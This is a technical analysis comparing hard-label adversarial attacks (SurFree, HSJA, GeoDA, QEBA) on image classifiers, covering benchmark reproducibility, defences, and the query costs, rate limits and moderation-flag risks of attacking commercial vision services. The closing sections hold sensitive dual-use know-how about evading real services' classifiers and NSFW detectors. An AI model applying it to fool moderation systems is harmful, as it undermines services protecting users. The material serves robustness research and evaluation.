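McNemar's test can compare two attacks on the same images when each result is either success or failure. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes it for comparing two classifiers, and it works the same way for two attacks. Let b be the number of images on which only SurFree succeeds, and c the number on which only the other attack does. The test ignores images on which both succeed or both fail. If the attacks are equally good, each of the b + c disagreements is like the toss of a fair coin.

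At a target distortion of 10 with 1,000 queries, SurFree's success rate is 0.57 and GeoDA's is 0.52, a difference of about 18 of the 350 images. Whether chance could explain this difference depends on the number of images on which only one attack succeeded, which can't be determined from the success rates. If there were 50 such images, SurFree would have succeeded on 34 and GeoDA on 16, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. If there were 150, the split would be 84 to 66, with a probability of about 17%. The difference would be significant at the 5% level only if there were no more than about 75 such images.

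Comparing the attacks image by image would hardly help settle the near-tie at a target of 5, where SurFree leads QEBA by about four images. Even if SurFree succeeded and QEBA failed on four images, and their outcomes matched on all the others, the two-sided p-value would be 0.125.

A paired test therefore requires the outcome for each image. If papers reported the smallest distortion that each attack reached on each image at each budget, readers could run the test for any target distortion. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) similarly asks authors who compare language models to publish pairwise differences with their standard errors and correlations. Repeated runs would also be useful for label-only attacks. SurFree's directions and the other attacks' perturbations are random, so two attacks can disagree on an image in one run and agree in the next.

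### The curves beyond 2,000 queries

Maho and colleagues also plotted the mean distortion over the 350 images against the number of queries. SurFree's curve is smooth and falls much faster than the others for about the first 750 queries. The other three curves have large plateaus, even after averaging, because each attack estimates gradients at the same query numbers for every image. Maho and colleagues point out that earlier papers plotted distortion against iterations, which hid these plateaus.

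The number of updates each attack can complete explains much of the results that follow. The update counts below follow from the query schedules, with 26 queries per binary search for HSJA and QEBA, a first batch of 70 queries for GeoDA, and about seven queries per direction for SurFree.

| Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA, initial batch 100 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 26 |
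| HSJA, initial batch 10 | 10 | 17 | 30 | 104 |
| GeoDA | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| QEBA | 3 | 7 | 15 | 78 |
| SurFree (directions tried) | about 70 | about 140 | about 290 | about 1,430 |

SurFree's lead is clearest at 500 queries, when it has tried about 70 directions while GeoDA and QEBA have each moved the image only three times. QEBA's batches stay at 100 queries, so it keeps updating the image at a steady rate and overtakes SurFree at about 3,750 queries, after roughly 29 updates.

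At 10,000 queries, QEBA had the lowest mean distortion at 2.09, followed by SurFree at 2.72, HSJA with an initial batch of 10 at 3.48, and GeoDA at 4.63. HSJA makes more updates than QEBA within this budget, and most of its batches are smaller, but the main difference is that HSJA samples from all pixels while QEBA samples from low-frequency patterns.

GeoDA fell from second place at a target of 10 with 2,000 queries to last place at 10,000, partly because of its schedule. Its eleventh update ends at around query 7,400. The twelfth batch then takes nearly 3,000 queries, and the search that uses the resulting estimate begins only after query 10,000. The reading at 10,000 therefore probably shows GeoDA's distortion from about 2,600 queries earlier. A reading at 10,500 might have been noticeably better for GeoDA and almost the same for the others.

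SurFree kept improving even as it lost the lead to QEBA. In the comparison of patterns, the same settings gave a mean distortion of 10.22 after 1,000 queries. Over the next 9,000 queries, distortion fell to 2.72, a factor of 3.8, which is slightly more than the factor of 3.2 that the flat-boundary formula gives for a tenfold increase in queries. Between 100 and 1,000 queries, the factor was only 1.7. SurFree therefore improves faster relative to the formula once it gets close to the original image, but QEBA gains more per query at that stage.

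Rounding the images to whole grey levels changes these results. The *RoBIC* benchmark does this at every iteration because a real image file can't store fractions of a grey level. In its test of an EfficientNet on 1,000 ImageNet images, SurFree stopped improving within 3,000 queries, while QEBA and GeoDA were still improving after 5,000. SurFree still had a much lower half-distortion than either of them.

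Rounding plausibly accounts for both results. SurFree's moves become small late in an attack. A turn of 7° at a distortion of 5 changes pixel values by an average of 0.4 grey levels, and rounding cancels many changes of that size. QEBA's test perturbations are far smaller, so rounding can spoil its gradient estimates from the start. The crossover at 3,750 queries may therefore not apply to an attacker who has to submit ordinary image files, though the change of network could also have contributed to the results.

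### Three images, from easy to hard

Maho and colleagues tracked three of the attacks on three photographs, which they chose as easy, medium and difficult for SurFree. The table gives the ℓ2 distortion and the label the network returned after 1,000 queries.

| Original image | Attack | 100 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chickadee (easy) | SurFree | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | American dipper |
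| Chickadee (easy) | GeoDA | 18.9 | 9.7 | 5.8 | brambling |
| Chickadee (easy) | QEBA | 60.6 | 33.7 | 20.8 | stingray |
| King penguin (medium) | SurFree | 14.9 | 8.7 | 5.4 | stone wall |
| King penguin (medium) | GeoDA | 15.8 | 4.5 | 2.6 | megalith |
| King penguin (medium) | QEBA | 25.2 | 4.8 | 2.6 | stone wall |
| Warthog (difficult) | SurFree | 21.9 | 18.4 | 13.5 | triceratops |
| Warthog (difficult) | GeoDA | 49.4 | 31.3 | 18.9 | tusker |
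| Warthog (difficult) | QEBA | 58.3 | 24.3 | 13.6 | wombat |

Distortion varies as much between images as between attacks. After 1,000 queries, SurFree's distortion on the warthog was 15 times its distortion on the chickadee. The ranking of the attacks also changes from image to image. GeoDA and QEBA both reached half of SurFree's distortion on the penguin, and QEBA matched SurFree on the warthog. At a target distortion of 5, a paired test would count the penguin against SurFree, since GeoDA and QEBA met the target and SurFree did not.

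QEBA's distortions at 100 queries are probably those of its first boundary points, because it doesn't finish its first gradient estimate until about query 126. On the chickadee, it then reduced the distortion by two thirds but stayed in the stingray region, which illustrates how its starting image can lead it to a poor local minimum. On the warthog, by contrast, GeoDA's label changed from armadillo to tusker, and SurFree's changed from cliff dwelling to triceratops.

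Maho and colleagues judged SurFree's artefacts less annoying than those of the other two attacks, but they report no test with viewers. Part of the difference presumably comes from SurFree's image-shaped patterns.

### Running time

HSJA was the fastest attack per query, taking 4.1 seconds to run 1,000 queries for one image on the ResNet-18, compared with 7.8 seconds for SurFree, 9.6 for GeoDA and 9.8 for QEBA. All four submit the same number of images, so the differences come from the attacks' own calculations and from how many images they submit at once. HSJA works directly on pixels and doesn't have to convert frequency patterns into images.

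At a target distortion of 10, SurFree still takes less time than HSJA for a similar result. If running time is proportional to the number of queries, SurFree reaches a success rate of 0.44 in about 3.9 seconds per image, and HSJA reaches 0.40 in about 8.2 seconds. These timings depend on the machine, programming language and code quality, so Hansen and colleagues count evaluations instead of seconds.

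## Why the same attack scores differently from study to study

After 1,000 queries on ImageNet, HSJA's median distortion was 9.75 in the test by its developers, Chen and colleagues, and 14.56 in *GeoDA*, although both tests used a pre-trained ResNet-50. When Maho and colleagues ran HSJA against a ResNet-18, it succeeded on only 23% of images within a distortion of 10. Interpolating between their success rates gives a median of about 16 to 18. The two later studies roughly agree, and both found a much higher distortion than HSJA's developers did.

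### HSJA on the same network in two papers

*GeoDA* re-measured both HSJA and the Boundary Attack in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, so the two papers overlap on twelve medians.

| Attack | Queries | Chen and colleagues | *GeoDA* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA, ℓ2 | 1,000 | 9.75 | 14.56 | 1.5 |
| HSJA, ℓ2 | 5,000 | 2.30 | 4.01 | 1.7 |
| HSJA, ℓ2 | 20,000 | 0.84 | 1.85 | 2.2 |
| HSJA, ℓ∞ | 1,000 | 0.057 | 0.062 | 1.1 |
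| HSJA, ℓ∞ | 5,000 | 0.017 | 0.031 | 1.8 |
| HSJA, ℓ∞ | 20,000 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 1.7 |
| Boundary Attack, ℓ2 | 1,000 | 36.86 | 47.92 | 1.3 |
| Boundary Attack, ℓ2 | 5,000 | 31.95 | 24.67 | 0.8 |
| Boundary Attack, ℓ2 | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.13 | 1.9 |
| Boundary Attack, ℓ∞ | 1,000 | 0.262 | 0.297 | 1.1 |
| Boundary Attack, ℓ∞ | 5,000 | 0.234 | 0.185 | 0.8 |
| Boundary Attack, ℓ∞ | 20,000 | 0.030 | 0.052 | 1.7 |

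Batch size can't explain the gap, because the 6, 17 and 42 iterations that *GeoDA* lists for HSJA at the three budgets are each within one of what the standard schedule gives. With an initial batch of 10, HSJA would already have made about 17 updates by the 1,000th query. The choice of average can't explain it either, because both papers report medians.

Uncounted queries are also an unlikely cause. The run in *GeoDA* reached a distortion of 4.01 at 5,000 queries and 1.85 at 20,000. Interpolating between Chen and colleagues' medians puts their run at the same distortions after about 2,700 and 6,700 queries, so the lag grew from about 2,300 queries to more than 13,000. Finding a starting image takes a fixed number of queries, so leaving those out of one count would produce a constant lag. Leaving out the binary searches would make a difference of about 14% at the smallest budget and 6% at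 the largest.

The choice of images may account for part of the gap. Chen and colleagues used 100 images from ten classes, and *GeoDA* used 350 random images. If the distortions follow the exponential curve from the *RoBIC* benchmark, the 95% range for the median at 1,000 queries is about 7.2 to 12.8 for Chen and colleagues and 12.5 to 16.9 for *GeoDA*. At 20,000 queries the ranges are 0.6 to 1.1 and 1.6 to 2.1, too far apart for chance to explain the difference. But this calculation treats the images as independent, and ten unusually easy classes could lower the median at every budget. However, the Boundary Attack's median at 5,000 queries was lower in *GeoDA* than in the other study in both norms, which is hard to explain if *GeoDA*'s images were simply harder.

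The starting images probably differed too. The Boundary Attack makes little progress in its first 1,000 queries, so its median at that point roughly indicates the starting distance. That median was 30% higher in *GeoDA*. Chen and colleagues started untargeted attacks from the original image blended with noise, but their general description of the algorithm, apparently by mistake, assigns the noise to targeted attacks and a photograph of another class to untargeted ones. A programmer who followed that description would start from a different kind of image.

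On a real boundary, the starting point can determine which class region the attack enters and where it gets stuck. If the boundary were flat, the distance to the starting point would hardly matter. By the formula for SurFree, doubling the initial distortion from 39 to 78 raises the distortion after ten directions by only about 4%. Liu and colleagues note that attacks start from noise, random images or a pattern that brightens every pixel, and that researchers have paid much less attention to this choice than to the search itself.

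Differences in code are another possible cause, and they could produce a gap that grows with the budget. At a distortion of 2, HSJA's published formula changes each pixel value by about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Neighbouring single-precision numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a program that stores images in single precision would round away much of the perturbation. A program that uses larger perturbations, such as Holistic AI's, would not have this problem. This is a conjecture, but it is easy to test by running the same code in single and double precision.

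The published figures therefore make batch size, the choice of average and uncounted queries unlikely explanations. They can't be used to separate the effects of the images, starting points, code and exact network weights, because all of these may have changed at once. The third study, the SurFree paper, also used a different network, a ResNet-18. *GeoDA*'s supplement reports larger distortions on a ResNet-101 than on a ResNet-50. If that trend extends to smaller networks, a ResNet-18 should have been easier to attack, so the change of network is unlikely to explain HSJA's poor result in that paper.

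### GeoDA's place in the ranking

Maho and colleagues found that GeoDA had the highest mean distortion of the four attacks after 10,000 queries. But the *GeoDA* paper reports that after 20,000 queries, the attack's median distortion was 1.06 in the full space and 1.01 in the subspace, compared with 1.85 for HSJA.

GeoDA's lead over HSJA depends on which measurement of HSJA one uses. GeoDA would be behind if compared with the 0.84 that Chen and colleagues measured for HSJA. Only one of GeoDA's six ℓ2 medians, the subspace result at 1,000 queries, is lower than their figure for HSJA. A comparison within one paper is fairer because both attacks face the same network, but it also depends on how well the researchers ran their competitor's code.

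The SurFree study also measured GeoDA in a less favourable way. *GeoDA* plans a separate schedule for each query budget so that the last search comes at the end of the run, but the SurFree study's reading at 10,000 queries probably fell in the middle of a batch. The study also reported the mean, which a few failed searches can raise, while *GeoDA* reports the median.

A later comparison shows that changing only the network can reverse the attacks' ranking. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* tested all four attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images against two networks, Inception-v4 and a Swin Transformer. None of the four was the authors' own, so they had no obvious reason to favour one. The table gives mean ℓ2 distortions for untargeted attacks, with the average change in grey levels in brackets because Inception-v4 takes larger images.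 The ResNet-18 column comes from Maho and colleagues, who used an initial batch of 10 for HSJA.

| Attack | ResNet-18, 10,000 queries | Inception-v4, 2,000 | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Swin, 2,000 | Swin, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA | 3.48 (2.3) | 44.53 (21.9) | 11.65 (5.7) | 45.86 (30.1) | 10.64 (7.0) |
| GeoDA | 4.63 (3.0) | 20.12 (9.9) | 9.69 (4.8) | 36.92 (24.3) | 19.12 (12.6) |
| QEBA | 2.09 (1.4) | 16.54 (8.1) | 3.66 (1.8) | 31.11 (20.4) | 7.02 (4.6) |
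| SurFree | 2.72 (1.8) | 38.48 (18.9) | 13.82 (6.8) | 34.28 (22.5) | 13.06 (8.6) |

On Inception-v4, GeoDA was ahead of HSJA at every budget, though its lead shrank from 24 at 2,000 queries to 2 at 10,000. On Swin, HSJA overtook GeoDA at about 4,000 queries and finished far ahead. Studies that stop at different budgets can therefore report opposite rankings even if all their measurements are correct.

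At 10,000 queries, QEBA has the lowest distortion on all three networks, while the rank of each other attack varies by network. SurFree's early lead disappears on the two newer networks, where QEBA is already ahead at 2,000 queries. HSJA overtakes SurFree at about 4,000 queries on Inception-v4 and between 4,000 and 6,000 on Swin, but is still behind it at 10,000 on ResNet-18.

The Inception-v4 means for GeoDA and SurFree after 2,000 queries are the same as those in the earlier Prior-OPT paper by Ma and colleagues, and the two papers share authors, so the matching results should count as one measurement.

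The same comparison ran SurFree as a targeted attack, which Maho and colleagues had not tried. After 20,000 queries, the mean distortion on Inception-v4 was 9.25 for QEBA, 19.52 for HSJA and 23.15 for SurFree. On Swin, the means were 8.91, 12.75 and 18.73, respectively.

### Low-frequency patterns on a transformer

Part of SurFree's decline may come from its settings. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* marks QEBA as using a subspace, but not SurFree or GeoDA. If SurFree drew its directions from all pixels, it did not use the 8 × 8 block patterns that had given it much of its advantage.

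Comparing the results on Inception-v4 and Swin helps check which attacks used a subspace. From Inception-v4 to Swin, the distortion at 10,000 queries, measured in grey levels, rose by a factor of 1.2 for HSJA and 1.3 for SurFree, but by 2.6 for QEBA. It rose by 2.5 for CGBA-H and 2.7 for AHA, which the table also marks as using a subspace. SurFree's small increase fits its mark as an attack that samples all pixels. GeoDA has the same mark, but its distortion rose by 2.6, like that of the subspace attacks, so it may have run with its default low-frequency patterns.

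A plausible explanation is that Swin's gradient is less concentrated in low frequencies than Inception-v4's. The ARS-OPT results are consistent with this, as using a subspace reduced the attack's distortion after 10,000 queries by a factor of 2.4 on Inception-v4 and 1.8 on Swin. A subspace chosen on convolutional networks would therefore still help on this transformer, but less.

### Transformers and CLIP

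Chen and colleagues concluded that a network's design has little influence on label-only attacks if the data and training method stay the same. After 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, HSJA's median distortion was 0.56 on a ResNet and 0.48 on a DenseNet. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.20 on the ResNet and 0.25 on the DenseNet. Both networks are convolutional, and the later results for Swin and Inception-v4 don't support extending the conclusion to transformers, although those two models may also differ in their training.

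Results also vary between transformers. After 2,000 queries, GeoDA and SurFree both had much lower mean distortions on the ViT that Ma and colleagues attacked than on Swin. GeoDA's mean distortion was lower than SurFree's on the ViT but slightly higher on Swin.

Sign-OPT, which submits almost the same test images as HSJA, is the best available guide to how the four attacks perform on CLIP. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* reports that Sign-OPT's mean distortion on the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP fell only from 49.4 after 2,000 queries to 35.7 after 10,000. On Swin, it fell from 53.4 to 9.9 over the same range.

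With two surrogate models, PARS-OPT reached a mean distortion of 8.4 on the same CLIP model, so the shortest distance to the decision boundary averages no more than that. Sign-OPT ended at more than four times this distance. Its poor result therefore reflects the search's slow progress as well as any extra robustness in the model, and a low success rate for one label-only attack is weak evidence that CLIP is secure.

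### Models with defences

The first results for HSJA on defended models come from MNIST. Chen and colleagues tested three defences and counted an attack as successful if its distortion was within 0.3 in ℓ∞ or 3.0 in ℓ2.

| Defence | Limit | Queries | HSJA success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | ℓ∞ 0.3 | 1,000 | 86% |
| Defensive distillation | ℓ∞ 0.3 | 50,000 | 99% |
| Defensive distillation | ℓ2 3.0 | 2,000 | 91% |
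| Region-based classification | ℓ∞ 0.3 | 2,000 | 82% |
| Region-based classification | ℓ2 3.0 | 2,000 | 93% |
| Adversarial training | ℓ∞ 0.3 | 50,000 | 11.0% |

Distillation hardly affected HSJA, which never computes the gradient that this defence hides. Region-based classification, a randomised defence, classifies random points in a small cube around the image and returns the majority label. Near the boundary, that label can change from one query to the next, so a wrong answer may send a binary search to the wrong place. Chen and colleagues found that this made HSJA unstable, and they fixed it by loosening the search tolerance to 0.01. HSJA then converged only slightly more slowly than on ordinary models. Without that adjustment, the defence would have looked stronger than it was.

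Of the three defences, only adversarial training withstood HSJA, which succeeded 11.0% of the time and left the network with an accuracy of 87.58%. Chen and colleagues report a lower rate, 7.4%, for BIM, which has full access to the network. The low rate for HSJA therefore came from a more robust network, and better access would not necessarily have raised it. The limit of 0.3 lets each pixel change by up to 77 grey levels, which is acceptable for black-and-white digits but would ruin a photograph, so these rates don't show how well the attacks would work on ImageNet at the limits used there.

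Adversarial training also lowers success rates on ImageNet, but less completely at the limits researchers have tested. In the DPAttack study, RayS's success rate with 1,000 queries was about half as high on an adversarially trained WideResNet as on an ordinary ResNet-50. The two networks also differ in design, so the training may not account for the whole drop. *RobustBlack* found that stronger defences can resist attacks much better.

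*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* also ran tests on adversarially trained ImageNet networks and on MIMIR, a 2025 defence that it describes as the best on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. The paper reports the lowest distortions for its own attacks. The surrogate for PARS-OPT was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, so these results assume an attacker who knows or guesses that the target is robust.

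### Comparing published success rates

*Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) surveyed 20 attacks and compiled their published results without rerunning the attacks. It describes each paper's definition of success with three yes-or-no conditions: the image must be misclassified, the attack must stay within a query budget, and the distortion must stay within a limit. Two success rates are comparable only if they use the same conditions with the same query budget, norm and distortion limit.

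For example, ZO-ADMM and the Square attack, which both use the classifier's scores, were tested on an Inception-v3. The reported success rate is 100% for ZO-ADMM and 92.2% for the Square attack. These rates measure different things, because only the Square attack had to stay within a distortion limit.

Mahmood and Rathbun write in the survey's introduction that SurFree can create an adversarial example with 500 queries or fewer, but they leave out the distortion limit. Maho and colleagues found that SurFree succeeded within 500 queries for 90% of images with a distortion limit of 30, but for only 23% with a limit of 5. The framework also treats each attack as deterministic, which Mahmood and Rathbun acknowledge is a simplification.

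*Transferability of White-box Perturbations* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists the average number of queries that attacks need for a success rate above 90% on ImageNet, to the nearest power of ten. The figure is 100,000 for HSJA and 10,000 each for SurFree and QEBA-I, the version of QEBA with surrogate models. GeoDA is not in the table. Neither the table nor the definitions it refers to give a numerical distortion limit.

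These figures are hard to interpret without the missing limit. In Maho and colleagues' test, both SurFree and HSJA succeeded on more than 90% of images within 2,000 queries at a distortion of 30. The much larger query counts from Shen and colleagues must refer to a stricter limit, a harder test or both. Their tenfold gap between SurFree and HSJA is also hard to reconcile with the results on Inception-v4 and Swin, where HSJA had the lower mean distortion after 10,000 queries. Shen and colleagues compiled the table to introduce their own attack, to which they assign 100 queries.

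A shared benchmark can remove some of these differences by running every attack on the same images and networks. *BlackboxBench* covers several label-only attacks, including the Boundary Attack and GeoDA. But someone still has to choose each attack's settings, and the case of SurFree's patterns suggests that this choice can change the ranking.

### What a comparable report must state

For other researchers to reproduce a success rate or compare it with their own, a report needs to give the following information.

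- **Definition of success:** whether the attack is targeted, the norm, the target distortion, the query budget, the image size and the range of pixel values.
- **Victim:** the exact weights, the accuracy on clean images, and any adversarial training, randomness or rounding of inputs.
- **Images:** a list of the files, or at least their number, the classes and the rule for selecting them.
- **Start:** the starting image for each attack, and whether the total includes the queries used to find it.
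- **Code:** the version, batch sizes, search tolerance, perturbation size, subspace and numerical precision, and for GeoDA the budget that its schedule assumes.
- **Results for each image:** the smallest distortion at each budget, from several runs with different random seeds.

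## What the queries cost against a real service

Commercial image-recognition services charge so little per image that the price of queries hardly limits a label-only attack. In September 2025, Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* listed label detection at $1.50 per 1,000 images after a free monthly allowance of 1,000, falling to $1.00 above five million images a month. In July 2026, AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* listed a similar service at $1.00 per 1,000 for the first million images. Oracle charged $0.25 per 1,000 in March 2025. The table gives the cost of attacking one image, excluding free allowances.

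| Queries | Google Cloud | AWS | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $0.75 | $0.50 | $0.13 |
| 2,000 | $3.00 | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| 20,000 | $30.00 | $20.00 | $5.00 |

At Google's price, the 1.2 million queries that the Boundary Attack needed to converge on a single image would cost $1,800. A test with 1,000 images and 10,000 queries per image, the size of some recent comparisons, would cost about $12,500.

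### Cost per success

Many attacks fail, so the cost per successful attack is the cost per image divided by the success rate S(d_t, K). The next table uses Google's price and the success rates that Maho and colleagues measured on a ResNet-18, so it shows what an untargeted attack would cost if the service were as easy to fool as that network.

| Target distortion | Queries | HSJA | GeoDA | QEBA | SurFree |
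|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 500 | $1.34 | $0.95 | $1.06 | $0.83 |
| 30 | 2,000 | $3.06 | $3.13 | $3.09 | $3.03 |
| 10 | 500 | $5.77 | $3.00 | $2.34 | $1.70 |
| 10 | 2,000 | $7.50 | $4.29 | $4.35 | $4.11 |
| 5 | 500 | $10.71 | $5.36 | $4.41 | $3.26 |
| 5 | 2,000 | $23.08 | $7.69 | $6.38 | $6.00 |

In every case, a success costs less on average with 500 queries than with 2,000, because quadrupling the budget never quadruples the success rate. An attacker who can use any of many images would therefore give up early on the difficult ones. An attacker who must alter one particular image can't do this, and may need far more queries than the average suggests.

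The costs in the table are also for an attacker who uses the whole query budget on every image. Stopping as soon as the distortion reaches the target would cost less. With SurFree and a target of 10, 44% of runs would stop within 500 queries, another 13% by 1,000 and another 16% by 2,000. The average run would then use between about 770 and 1,210 queries, and a success would cost between $1.57 and $2.49 instead of $4.11.

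A smaller query budget can make a successful targeted attack more expensive. At the success rates Li and colleagues measured for QEBA-S with a distortion limit of 3.9, a success costs $94 with 5,000 queries per run, $47 with 10,000 and $43 with 20,000. Few runs meet that limit within 5,000 queries, so most of the money goes on failed runs. HSJA would cost $107 per success with 20,000 queries. A good surrogate model could reduce the cost of either kind of attack.

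### Rate limits and waiting for answers

In 2019, Chen and colleagues cited a limit of 1,800 requests a minute for Google's service, and Google Cloud still listed that limit in August 2026. A request can contain up to 16 images, but label detection is also limited to 1,800 images a minute, so putting more images in each request doesn't help. Customers can ask for a higher limit.

At 30 queries a second, 500 queries take at least 17 seconds, 2,000 take 67 seconds and 20,000 take 11 minutes. An attack reaches this speed only while it has queries ready to send. Gradient batches can run in parallel, but each step of a binary search and almost all of SurFree's queries depend on the previous answer.

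The table estimates the time for one image, assuming that each answer takes 0.2 seconds and that batches run at Google's limit.

| Attack | 500 queries | 2,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoDA | 34 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 12 minutes |
| HSJA | 31 seconds | 1.8 minutes | 14 minutes |
| QEBA | 35 seconds | 2.3 minutes | 23 minutes |
| SurFree | 1.7 minutes | 6.7 minutes | 67 minutes |

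QEBA falls behind HSJA at large budgets because its batches stay at 100 queries, so it runs many more binary searches. In Maho and colleagues' laboratory timings, SurFree reached a similar result faster than HSJA, but a network delay of 0.2 seconds would cancel that advantage. At a target distortion of 10, SurFree's 500 queries take almost as long as HSJA's 2,000.

Waiting matters less to someone who attacks many images at once. A SurFree run sends five queries a second, so six simultaneous runs would reach Google's limit of 30. At that rate, an attacker could send 2.6 million queries a day, enough to attack nearly 1,300 images with 2,000 queries each. A day's queries would cost about $3,900.

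AWS's *Amazon Rekognition endpoints and quotas* lists default limits of 50 or 100 image calls a second in Northern Virginia, Oregon and Ireland, depending on the operation, and 5 or 25 in most other regions. At five calls a second, sending queries in batches has no advantage, and HSJA, GeoDA and QEBA take as long as SurFree.

### Rounding to whole grey levels

The laboratory success rates may not hold against a real service, because an uploaded image usually stores each colour value as one of 256 levels. HSJA and QEBA use test perturbations far smaller than one level. At a distortion of 39, a perturbation of the published size typically moves the image about 0.0000007 along the normal to the boundary, while rounding moves it about 0.001, roughly 1,700 times as far. Rounding therefore determines which side of the boundary the image lands on, and nearly every query in the batch returns the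 same label.

Li and colleagues ran into this problem when they attacked commercial services with QEBA. Their correction is to round each test image before submitting it and to use the perturbation that remains after rounding. If P is the rounding operation and b the boundary point, the i-th perturbation becomes

P(b + δuᵢ) − b,

and the attack averages these differences, with their signs, in place of the intended perturbations.

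This makes the estimate consistent with the images the classifier received, but it can't recover information that rounding has removed. At the published perturbation size, only about 20 of the 150,528 values in a test image would round differently from those in the boundary point. For the labels to vary usefully, the perturbation's length must be around 0.4 or more, which is about 1% of a distortion of 39 but 10% of a distortion of 4. At the smaller distortion, the boundary has to be nearly flat over a much wider area relative to the remaining distance, so rounding should hurt most late in an attack.

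### Unknown preprocessing and different labels

A service may also resize, crop or compress an image before classifying it. If it processes every image the same way, the attacker can treat this preprocessing as part of the classifier, and the labels still reveal a decision boundary. However, preprocessing may remove some of the attacker's changes, which then add distortion without affecting the label. For example, ImageNet networks commonly use only the central 224 × 224 pixels of a 256 × 256 image, so changes to the other 23% of the pixels have no effect.

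Resizing weakens fine noise more than smooth patterns. If a service halves an image's width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels, independent noise in each pixel shrinks by half, while a pattern that varies slowly across the image hardly changes. The low-frequency patterns of QEBA and GeoDA should therefore survive resizing better than HSJA's noise. JPEG compression rounds the strength of each frequency within blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, which can remove a weak pattern.

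Random preprocessing is a bigger obstacle, because the same image can get different labels on different queries. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues added random cropping and resizing to systems that already monitored queries for signs of an attack, which lowered attack success rates by up to 26.5%. Their attacker could see the classifier's scores, so the effect on a label-only attack may differ.

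The service's labels also add uncertainty. ImageNet's classes are narrow, so an untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the predicted label from one bird species to another, as SurFree did with the chickadee. A service that labels both the original and the altered image "bird" would still be right. Services can also return several labels for one image, so the attacker has to decide which of them must disappear for the attack to count as a success.

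### Tests on commercial services

Li and colleagues tested QEBA on two commercial face-recognition services in 2020, using one pair of images for each. MEGVII's Face++ compares two photographs and returns its confidence that they show the same person. Li and colleagues counted anything above 50% as a match. They started from a photograph of a man and moved it towards a photograph of a woman, while ensuring that the service still matched it to the man.

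In this test, HSJA had hardly reduced the distance after more than 6,000 queries. The image still showed two pairs of eyes, because the man's eyes were higher in the frame than the woman's. QEBA reached smaller distortions with smoother changes.

The second test used the face detector in Microsoft's Azure service. Li and colleagues started from a picture of a cat, in which the detector found no face, and moved it towards the same photograph of the woman. They wanted an image that plainly showed her face but that the detector still labelled "no face". QEBA again ended with less distortion than HSJA.

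Neither test sets a distortion limit, so neither gives a success rate. Even with a limit, one success in one attempt would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 2.5%, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. The tests do show that the attacks can run on a real service with rounded pixels.

One query can require more than one billable call. To compare two faces on Azure, a customer calls the detector on each photograph and then calls a separate function to compare the results. An attacker could run the detector on the reference photograph once and reuse the result, but each altered image would still need two calls.

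A later paper, *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023), compared RayS with the paper's own version of it on a commercial detector of "not safe for work" (NSFW) images. The paper's version triggered the detector 2.2 times less often. This figure doesn't show how often either attack would succeed on a random set of images.

### When some queries cost more than others

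Debenedetti and colleagues counted how often an attack triggers the detector because they consider the total number of queries an incomplete measure of what an attacker spends and risks. A developer who pays Google to check images for explicit content pays the same price whatever the result, but someone who uploads a flagged image to a social network may have their account suspended.

They call a query "flagged" if the classifier assigns it to a disallowed class. The attacker starts with a disallowed image, so a flagged query is one on the correctly classified side of the boundary. The total cost is

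Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total and Q_flagged are the numbers of all queries and flagged queries, c₀ is the basic cost of any query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flag.

Both numbers come from attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, with each image's original class treated as disallowed. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach a median distortion of 10 in ℓ2 or 8 grey levels in ℓ∞.

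| Norm | Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| ℓ2 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| ℓ2 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| ℓ2 | HSJA | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| ℓ∞ | HSJA | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| ℓ∞ | RayS | 328 | 244 | 74% |

HSJA took 1,752 queries, close to the roughly 1,600 estimated by interpolating between the medians in *GeoDA* but well above the 1,000 or fewer its developers needed.

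If flags are expensive, query prices hardly matter. Suppose a service suspends an account after ten flagged images and a new account costs $5, so each flag costs $0.50. HSJA's 953 flags would then cost about $477 and use up 96 accounts, while its queries would cost $2.63 at Google's price.

The share of flagged queries depends on how an attack searches. Attacks that estimate a gradient at the boundary get about half their labels from each side, because small perturbations of a boundary point land on both sides. HSJA uses 93% of its queries to test single points, of which 55% are flagged, and 7% for binary searches, of which 43% are flagged. The Boundary Attack uses all its queries to test single points, and most return the original label. RayS uses 36% of its queries to test single points, of which 67% are flagged, and 64% for binary searches, of which 78% are flagged.

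The comparison does not include SurFree, GeoDA or QEBA, but we can roughly estimate their share of flagged queries from how they search. About half of GeoDA's and QEBA's queries should be flagged, as with HSJA. SurFree's share should be closer to the Boundary Attack's, because every failed angle returns the original label. If half of its directions fail at all six angles, about 80% of its queries are flagged.

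On this estimate, SurFree loses most of its early lead when flags are the main constraint. With 500 queries and a target distortion of 10, it succeeds on 44% of images and triggers about 400 flags per image. QEBA could make about 750 queries for the same number of flags and would succeed on roughly 40% of images.

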